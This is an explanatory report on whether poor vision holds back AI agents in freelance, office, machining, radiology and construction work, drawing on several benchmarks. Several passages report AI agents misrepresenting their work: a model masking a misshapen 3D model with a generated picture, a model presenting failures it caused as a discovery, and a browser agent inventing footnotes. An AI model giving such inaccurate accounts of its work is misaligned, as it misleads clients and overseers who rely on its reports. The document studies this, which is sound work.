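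OSWorld's tasks are also short. The newer OSWorld 2.0 has 108 professional workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports that the best agent completed only 20.6% of them, though it scored 54.8% with partial credit. Common failures included forgetting a requirement, overlooking information that appeared partway through and not checking the result. Better vision might help an agent notice new information, but it wouldn't stop the agent from forgetting a requirement.

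Success in one set of programs doesn't guarantee success in another. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of software, and GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of the tasks. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model, scored 52.3% on OSWorld but only 5.7% on OpenComputer. It may have learned methods that work in OSWorld's programs but help little in others.

*OS-Omni* (2026) compared agents with people on several operating systems. People with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks before completed 77.3% of them on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% and GPT-6 Astra 66.1%. All three leading models beat people on Linux, which OSWorld also uses. But the best model was 25.6 percentage points behind people on Apple's macOS and 33.5 points behind on iOS, the iPhone's system.

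A Mac screen isn't obviously harder to read than a Linux one, so training probably explains more of the difference in agents' scores than vision does. Developers have had a public Linux benchmark to work with since 2024. In the office that manages flats, an agent may handle the web browser and spreadsheets but struggle with the twenty-year-old tenancy database. Training on that database might then help more than a general improvement in vision.

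## Tests on whole paid projects

An agent can meet most of the criteria for a job and still deliver work no client would pay for. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) counts a freelance project as completed only if a reasonable client would accept the whole project. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. Although much of the work is design, these low rates do not strongly support the visual explanation. Many of the failures had nothing to do with misreading an image, and the index excludes most kinds of writing because AI could already do much of it.

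### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built the *Remote Labor Index* with Scale AI, the company behind VisualToolBench. The index contains 240 projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought most of them as past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each.

Each project consists of a brief, any files the job needs and the work the professional delivered. One brief is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording. Others are for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and a browser game in which falling objects merge. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

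The agent receives the brief and the files but can't ask the client questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equally good, or find it better overall. The project counts as automated unless a majority judge that the client would reject the work. Mazeika and colleagues had found that detailed checklists often missed what mattered, because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

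The judges took about 11 minutes per comparison and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. That rate is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every project the judges had passed. They also re-examined 50 chosen at random and found none the judges had wrongly failed. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the best agent's true automation rate in 2025 could have been as high as about 8%.

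The team keeps all but ten of the projects private so that AI developers can't train on them. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### The rise from 2.5% to about 16%

The latest scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update that added three models. The table gives some of the scores so far, with the number of projects each rate implies.

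| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (October 2025) | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. With only 240 projects, chance could shift the score by more than that. A standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and from about 1% to 5% for Manus. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

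The agents also had a much better set-up in July. In the first round, a session usually ended after an hour, and the average project cost $2.34 in AI fees. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A separate "critic" agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

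The extra time and software can't explain most of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the test team had already extended the time limit and installed more programs when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. The three July models worked under similar conditions, yet Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but hasn't published by how much.

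A 16% success rate may still be too low for a client to save money by sending every project to AI. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 each time, it would have to succeed on about 24% of average-priced projects for the client to break even, not counting the cost of reviewing the work. In the first round, the agents also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

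The July update doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5's rate was nearly double that of Opus 4.8, so today's best rate could be well above 16%.

### What went wrong in the first round

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges described in roughly 400 evaluations by type. One piece of work could have several faults, so the percentages for each type add up to more than 100%.

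| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency between files | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

None of these categories counts misread images separately. The floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches could be a perception problem, but the robotic voice-overs and empty files clearly aren't. The eight-second video was probably that short because of the limits of the video generators agents used at the time.

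Weak vision could still have caused many of these faults indirectly, by keeping agents from noticing them. A freelancer looks at the work before sending it, and would notice that the animation stopped after eight seconds or that the windows moved between pictures of the house. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at something or trying it out.

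An agent may also miss its mistakes because it doesn't look for them. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically. Better vision would help an agent that looked at the pictures of its house and missed the moving windows, but it wouldn't help an agent that never opened them.

### A ring and a bathroom

In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval, instead of its rectangular emerald-cut one. The freelancer has to deliver an updated 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Scale AI says an agent failed at this in the first round when it ignored the client's picture and used an image generator to make two new rings that didn't match each other.

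That failure is weak evidence about how well the agent could see, because the agent didn't use the picture it was supposed to edit. By July, Fable 5 was producing a much better ring. On close inspection, though, the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional. A jeweller would notice the prongs at once. Fable 5 may not have seen the crude rounding, or it may have seen it and accepted it as good enough.

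Another project starts with a scanned official plan of a flat, photographs of its bathroom and an image with extra measurements. The client wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, six furniture layouts, three bathroom designs with realistic pictures, and plans for the lighting, sockets and floors. A freelancer reported spending 22 hours on it.

This project depends on vision from the start. For example, the brief mentions a door between the living room and the veranda, but the agent has to find the door's position in the image of extra measurements. The scan is metric, while the furniture plans have to be in feet and inches, so an agent that read every number correctly could still get the conversions wrong.

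GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A builder who relied on the picture would have planned a room that wasn't in any of the other files. GPT-5.5 couldn't build the room well in 3D, and it covered this up with the picture. Misreading the scan can't explain the mismatch, since an AI that had misread a wall would normally get that wall wrong in both the picture and the 3D model.

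Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 drew more accurate plans and more detailed models, and Fable 5's were the best of the three. But the Center for AI Safety says no client would accept Fable 5's ring, bathroom project or tree-care advertisement as finished work. The center doesn't say how many of the remaining errors in the plan came from misread measurements.

### Longer projects weren't harder

Models succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer, which is why METR can express ability as a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in RLI, but found that each model's success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer.

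Whether the models could do a job depended more on the type of work than on how long it would take a person. They could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours. But they could not yet do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing a recorded song or testing a fast-moving game.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail because small, independent errors accumulate. If every hour of work brought the same risk of a fatal mistake, a 60-hour project would fail far more often than a 6-hour one. The results seem to fit the weak-step model better, in which an agent either can or can't do the one step a project depends on. That step could be reading a drawing, but it could also be hearing a melody or reacting quickly in a game.

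The data are too limited to show exactly how success varies with project length. The best model completed only 38 projects, and freelancers reported their own hours, which are missing for 16% of the projects. Models might do worse on longer projects within a single field, such as 3D modelling, even if no such pattern appears when all fields are combined.

### Why an automated judge overrated new models

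Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opens the agent's files and the professional's in real programs, compares them, and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The team set the pass mark so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human judges had. They then used the judge on two models whose work it hadn't judged before.

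| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge correctly rated both models above their predecessors, but it greatly overstated the improvement. People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed.

The Center for AI Safety blames the AI judge's poor computer skills. Discovering that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture didn't come from its 3D model requires opening the model, rotating it and looking at the walls. An AI that struggles to use 3D software to do the work will also struggle to use it to check the work, so it may rely on the picture, which looks fine.

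The critic may have made the problem worse. An agent that revises its work until another AI approves it will tend to fix the faults that an AI can detect and leave those that only a person would see. A judge that misses the same faults would then pass the work. The Center for AI Safety doesn't test this explanation, but any firm that uses one model to check another runs the same risk.

AI grading seems more reliable when the answer is mostly text. On OpenAI's GDPval, the automated grader agrees with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. This doesn't prove that the RLI judge's weakness is visual, because grading text also doesn't require operating unfamiliar software. Either way, firms can't yet count on cheap automatic checking for design work.

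### Whether the failures are mainly visual

The visual explanation would gain a lot of support if agents completed most data-analysis projects and almost no architecture projects. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the July update reports success rates by category, although the team must have the data.

The successes reported from the first round fit the visual explanation poorly. Agents did best at audio and image work, writing, and collecting data from websites. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing music, and produced logos and advertisements. Manus completed two Halloween advertisements that had to include the client's recipe photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a spreadsheet of happiness scores into an interactive world map.

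Agents can succeed at visual work, such as advertisements and maps, when the client leaves many details open. A client might accept any of many different Halloween advertisements, but a bathroom door has only one correct position. Scale AI similarly says that agents do well when they create something new from a simple request, and badly when they have to edit existing material or follow precise instructions with many steps. Precise editing often requires exact vision, which is also where models do worst in controlled tests, but it also requires an agent to remember every instruction and use the software well.

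GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands, and two when it could also take screenshots and click. The difference could easily be chance, and the set-ups differed in other ways too, but access to the screen brought no clear benefit, at least in 2025.

The choice of projects also makes visual work a larger share of AI's failures than it would be across all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, and most legal work for privacy reasons. They also needed work that judges could view in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming and desktop applications. About half of the remaining categories are types of design, illustration or 3D modelling.

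Mazeika and colleagues compare their mix of projects with Upwork's list of categories and find that it matches much more closely than earlier benchmarks did. But the list counts each category once, no matter how many jobs are in it, and they acknowledge that Upwork jobs lean more towards software. RLI therefore underrepresents the work that suits language models best.

If writing made up a quarter of the projects, and Fable 5 completed 60% of those and 15.8% of the rest, its automation rate would be about 27%. The 60% is invented, but any realistic figure for writing would raise the overall rate. RLI is good evidence that AI can't yet replace most freelance designers, but much weaker evidence about freelancers in general.

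### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Models score much higher on two other benchmarks of professional work. Brand and Burnham, of Epoch AI, compared them with RLI in February 2026:

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Type of work | Mostly design and other multimedia | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
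| Origin of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Written by professionals |
| Files given to the agent | Only what it needs | Many that it doesn't need | Only what it needs |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who marks the work | People | AI, using a list of required facts | People |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

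A typical GDPval task is to prepare a quotation for a medical equipment customer from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of cases and rated the two equal in another 14%, for a combined 74%.

Brand and Burnham give two reasons for the low RLI scores: the projects take people longer, and models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text. Length now looks like a poor explanation, since longer RLI projects proved no harder than shorter ones. The type of work, including visual work, may therefore explain more of the gap.

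The agents' tools also account for some of it. Adobe Photoshop and Fusion 360, which designers and engineers commonly use, don't run on the Linux desktop in the test, so agents had to use less capable programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD. In the first round, some agents relied on a separate video generator, and its flaws, such as garbled lettering, appeared in their work. A firm with professional design software might get better results if its agents could operate it.

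APEX-Agents shows that models can score poorly on tasks that involve little visual work. About 90% of its tasks call for a written answer. In one, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and must find the relevant papers among files about another client and other countries' laws. The best model scored 30%, 44 points below the best score on GDPval, although both benchmarks consist mostly of text and office files.

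Some of those 44 points probably come from the cluttered folders. Others come from the stricter marking and from how the tasks were chosen, since the task writers used language models to make them harder. Two text-heavy benchmarks can differ that much, so vision may not explain the whole gap between GDPval and RLI.

Results on GDPval also count against the visual explanation. MKA found that a model can do just as well on GDPval without an image viewer, and models matched professionals on it months ago. If poor vision were the only obstacle to business use, businesses should already have seen large gains in the kind of work it tests.

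But a high GDPval score doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job. In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. Brand and Burnham point out that real work also involves discussion, feedback and the employer's own policies, priorities and unfinished work. If AI scores highly, they expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

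### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's work. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), agents failed at all three tasks a researcher gave them in February: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from survey results, and transferring a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.

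The third task, which normally takes the researcher two hours, depended most on seeing the screen. Claude, working through a browser extension, clicked on a menu and reported that nothing had opened, although the menu had. It then tried to copy the article by scrolling through it and reading one screenshot after another. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text correctly but left out some footnotes and invented the others.

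*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger trial from October. It covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). The team marked the work by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

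Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria, but all their results would have needed revision or been unusable. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

Scores were higher on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The team had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out the task lowered Fable 5.1's average only slightly. If all tasks counted equally, a perfect score on this twelfth task would have raised the average to about 68%.

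The models Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard. Epoch is a small research organisation with high standards for its publications, so a firm with more routine work might already accept some output that Epoch rejects.

### Errors of sight, taste, judgement and context

Most of the failures that Epoch describes would have happened even if the models could see perfectly:

| What the AI did | Most likely kind of error |
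| --- | --- |
| Claude's browser extension missed a menu that had opened | Sight |
| ChatGPT Atlas put the cursor in the wrong place | Sight, or poor control of the screen |
| ChatGPT Atlas made up footnotes | Accuracy |
| Claude Code's copy of the economic model gave very different predictions | Programming or mathematics |
| Claude Opus 4.5 explained forecasters' mistakes without any evidence | Judgement |
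| Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a style that didn't suit the newsletter | Taste and missing context |
| GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery | Judgement |
| Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic | Taste, or possibly sight |

The researchers described the examples they found noteworthy, so these don't show how common each kind of error is. The two clearest errors in visual perception come from February, when agents were much worse at using a screen.

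GPT-6 Astra made a serious error of judgement while testing other models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. All the evidence it needed to notice this was in text, and a careful researcher would have wondered why so many runs had ended without an answer.

Missing context caused some of the problems with the newsletter article. Claude had read earlier posts but didn't know all of the researcher's preferences, and about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback weren't enough to fix this. Some of the remaining problems were visual, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The researcher still thought that data analysis, graph-making and missing context limited Claude more than its writing quality did.

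The cluttered graphic is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it packed in so much information that the graphic was hard to understand, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. The model may not have seen how crowded the page was, or it may have thought the extra information was worth the crowding.

Epoch could help decide between these explanations by showing Fable 5.1 both graphics without saying who made them, then asking it to list what each contains and choose the clearer one. If it described them wrongly, sight would be at least part of the problem. If it described both correctly but chose the crowded one, the problem would be taste. If it chose the designer's version, it could recognise a good graphic but hadn't applied that standard to its own work, and a separate critic might correct that.

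Fable 5.1 succeeded with basic charts, so poor vision is the less likely explanation for its difficulty with designed graphics. Both require the model to place labels, lines and colours correctly, but a designed graphic also requires it to decide what to leave out.

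## Industry cases: factories, hospitals and building sites

Poor vision is most likely to hold AI back in factories, hospitals and building sites, where people make many decisions by looking at things. In a 2025 machining test, poor vision was clearly the first obstacle, but a model that saw the part fairly well still planned impossible ways to make it. For decades, radiologists have had software that reads some kinds of scan, and its spread has depended at least as much on payment and liability as on accuracy. Building sites probably have the most varied visual work of the three, and there is the least evidence about how they use AI.

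### Planning how to machine a part

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen described a test from April 2025 that helps separate seeing a part from knowing how to make it. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket-engine parts, gave leading models a picture of a small brass part and its dimensions, and asked for a detailed plan to make it. The plan had to use a lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, and a mill, which cuts a clamped part with a spinning tool. Most machinists would consider the job routine.

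Models from OpenAI and Anthropic never gave a reasonable description of the part. They missed holes and the flat surfaces cut into its round body, or added holes that weren't there. In about a quarter of its attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features without inventing any. But it always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which a machinist needs to know about to choose the right cutter.

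Even when Gemini saw the part fairly accurately, its plans had serious faults. The part is a brass rod about 5 mm thick and more than ten times as long, so it can bend or vibrate when a tool presses on it. A machinist might start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the rod. Gemini overlooked the problem and, when asked about vibration, suggested pressing a support against the end of the rod, which can make thin brass bow. It also proposed clamping the rod by one end and then turning the clamp to drill a hole in that end, although the clamp would still cover the spot.

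Better vision alone would therefore not have been enough. Karvonen thinks that models lack this practical knowledge because machinists learn it from mentors and rarely write it down. The test can't show how much each weakness mattered, because it used one part and one judge, with no fixed scoring rule. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes about physics could have come from details it misread. Giving Gemini an accurate written description of the part would have separated the two causes.

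In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer, tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, could use engineering drawings to plan how to make two parts on a lathe. Andy wrote 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks for each part. A plan usually has to pass all of them, because one wrong step can ruin the steps after it. A plan that passes 38 of 40 checks (95%) may still produce scrap.

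The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. They read most dimensions correctly, although they sometimes confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one. Many other failures came from omitting a step, such as supporting the part, or from not planning ahead, such as leaving no room to cut the finished part off the bar. Every model avoided a mistake similar to Gemini's clamping mistake by identifying that one of the available bars was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to hold. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't raise their scores.

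Unlike the 2025 test, the newer one used drawings and needed no milling. Opus 4.6 is also now several versions old. But planning errors were prominent in both tests, so a model that read every drawing perfectly would still need a machinist to check its plan.

Specialised software can avoid much of the visual problem. Fortune (2025) describes CloudNC's Cam Assist, which runs through hundreds or thousands of ways a computer-controlled machine could make a part, picks a good one and writes the machine's instructions. Planning software of this kind normally starts from a digital 3D model, so it gets exact dimensions without interpreting a picture. CloudNC still finds training data extremely hard to obtain, which fits Karvonen's explanation for the general models' mistakes.

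### Inspecting products on a production line

Manufacturers were using cameras to find defects long before language models could read images. On a typical line, the camera stays in one place, the lighting doesn't change and the same product passes thousands of times a day. The software has to check only one thing, such as whether a bottle cap is crooked, and a machine removes any product that fails.

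A system like this can save a lot of work without being extremely accurate. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 are faulty, and the software catches 49 of those but wrongly rejects 1% of the good parts. An inspector then checks about 150 rejected parts, two-thirds of them good, instead of all 10,000. One faulty part a day gets through, which may be acceptable for bottle caps but not for brake discs.

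At the costs Svanberg and colleagues used for their bakery, a bare-bones inspection system would pay for itself over five years if it did the work of slightly more than three inspectors earning $48,000 each. A full custom system would have to do the work of about 13. A large plant that runs day and night may employ that many, but a workshop that makes a different part every week doesn't, and it would need new example images for each part. The workshop would benefit much more than the plant from a general model that could inspect a part from a drawing and a few instructions, so weak vision in general models holds it back more.

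Manufacturers rarely publish error rates for their inspection lines, and many of the public figures come from companies that sell the equipment. Medicine has much better evidence of what happened when it adopted narrow vision software on a large scale.

### Early software for breast X-rays

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). From 2001, Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

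The software had done well in early trials but not in clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. Those seven carried out 20% more biopsies after adopting it but found no more cancer. The high adoption rate therefore didn't show that the software read mammograms well or helped patients. The most likely reason for its spread is the extra Medicare payment, which ended in 2018.

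Doctors may also have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a different group found 68% without the marks. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had missed, so the doctors may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

Software of the same accuracy also saves radiologists less work than it saves factory inspectors. The inspector looks only at the rejects, but a radiologist using assistive software still has to read every scan. At the error rates in the factory example, a radiologist with 10,000 scans would read all of them and also check about 150 marks, 100 of them false. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says current tools that detect findings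 or put urgent scans first can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are real.

### General models against radiologists

A general model could in principle read any kind of scan. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested this on 50 difficult cases. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) added a newer model.

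| Reader | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- |
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro through the API, average of three runs (November 2025) | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a web interface (November 2025) | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 (September 2025) | 30% |

Gemini's lead over the trainees in the web interface is three cases out of 50, which could be chance. Its lead over GPT-5 is much larger. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix reliably and diagnosed a different bowel disorder. Gemini found the swollen appendix and ruled out several conditions that look similar. GPT-5's mistake seems to have begun with perception, and it then made its diagnosis too early.

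A larger version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists in accuracy. But the main score also depends on confidence. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

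Under this rule, two readers with the same number of correct diagnoses can get very different scores. With 10 points at stake in each of 200 cases, a reader who is always fully confident and gets 140 right scores 800. A reader who is fully confident on the same 140 but answers "I don't know" to the other 60 scores 1,400. Several models lost points by guessing, especially open models and those trained for medicine.

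A hospital that wanted AI to handle easy scans on its own would need the model to recognise which scans are easy. Better vision would reduce errors but wouldn't necessarily make the rest easier to spot. The test cases are unusually difficult, so these scores don't measure how often models misread routine scans.

### Approved products and their limits

Most products that hospitals can buy are much narrower. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports 1,039 radiology tools on the FDA's list of AI devices in December 2025, nearly 80% of the total. The list had passed 1,600 devices by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

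Most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of scan. Works in Progress reports that about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of imaging work. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of products to cover even a modest part of a day's scans.

Accuracy is still a problem within these narrow tasks. It can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model on its own scans, partly because the hospital's equipment or records differ from those used to train the model. One product labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks in the image. In a 2024 American College of Radiology survey, only 46% of radiologists said AI's overall accuracy met their expectations, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

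IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products that can work without a doctor reading the image. It shows how tightly a developer may have to define the task. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of this damage, and the software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, both centred on the same part of the eye. If glare or poor focus spoils a photograph, the software stops and refers the patient to a specialist. These rules exclude many of the unusual images that a radiologist has to deal with.

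Companies are now developing broader tools that draft reports from scans. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces another. The designation gives a company more help from the FDA during the product's review, but it isn't permission to sell the product. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

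### Payment, liability and the rest of a radiologist's job

Payment can quickly change how much imaging software is used. Some products measure plaque build-up in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Private insurers began covering this analysis in October 2025, and it received a permanent billing code in January 2026. Its share of heart CT claims rose from 1.90% in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The software is very unlikely to have become accurate enough in six months to explain that rise. However, the figures come from insurance claims, so part of the rise may be analysis that hospitals were already doing but had no good way to bill for.

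Liability mainly limits software that works alone. Works in Progress reports that malpractice contracts now often cover only scans that a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that removed the radiologist could lose its cover even if the software made fewer mistakes. But this obstacle is linked to accuracy, because insurers worry that one fault in a program could harm many patients, and good evidence of reliability might change their terms. The company that sells IDx-DR covers the damages itself if a clinic follows the rules for using it.

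Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as much work. The study's working day included meals, teaching and treating patients, so the limit would be higher for a radiologist who mostly reads scans.

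The radiology profession is still growing, despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

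Employment of radiologists could be rising even if AI helps them, because an ageing population needs more scans and faster work can increase demand. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Many hospitals made the same change in the early 2000s, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

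Accuracy is one of several limits on narrow products, and the plaque figures suggest that payment can matter more. But unreliable diagnosis would still seriously hinder a general model meant to replace radiologists, even if insurers and regulators had no objection.

### Estimating and inspecting on building sites

At construction firms, estimators work out quantities of material from drawings to price a job, and inspectors look at the work, or at photographs of it, to decide whether it's acceptable.

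Estimating is the more repetitive of the two, so it suits specialised software better. In Handoff's test, the company's own system scored slightly higher than professional estimators, while general models scored well below them. But a vendor's test doesn't show how often builders rely on such software for real bids, and a single miscount can be expensive. A builder who expects to keep 5% of the price as profit would lose almost all of that profit if one material made up a fifth of the costs and the job needed a quarter more of it than estimated. An estimator would still want to check the largest quantities, though that should take less time than counting everything.

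Inspecting a building site is much harder to turn into a fixed task than inspecting a production line. A camera above a production line records the same kind of object from the same angle all day, while photographs of a building site show different rooms, stages of work and lighting. Narrow software can look for one thing that occurs often, such as cracks in concrete. To decide whether a bathroom is ready for tiling, a system must interpret an unfamiliar scene and relate it to the plans, so general models' weakness with exact details matters a lot. These models can already do some of this work when someone else has collected the evidence, as Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 87% on MKA's road inspection shows.

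Better vision would still leave part of the inspector's job undone. Pipes and waterproofing get covered by walls and tiles, so somebody has to visit at the right time to photograph them. The results of the work can also take years to appear, as in Karvonen's example of rot caused by badly applied waterproofing. A developer training a model on photographs of waterproofing might not know for years which ones showed good work.

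In early 2025, Karvonen's friends and former colleagues in manufacturing and construction considered language models almost entirely useless for the hands-on core of their jobs. This evidence is informal, and such work requires physical manipulation as well as vision. There is little independent evidence on how often site-inspection software makes mistakes in daily use. Poor vision is a plausible obstacle to AI inspection, but there is too little evidence to say whether it matters more than site access, missing records or who is responsible for the result.

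### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies publicise the customers they win but rarely announce that a hospital cancelled a contract or a factory switched off its cameras, so published cases can't show how often AI succeeds. Surveys that include disappointed users are more informative. In one from 2025, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

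Vendors' figures can also measure something other than use. Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026) reports a forecast from Rad AI, which sells software for writing radiology reports. The projected 20% share represents more than 80 million exams a year at organisations that have chosen the company. It doesn't show how many reports radiologists already write with the software, or whether it saves them time.

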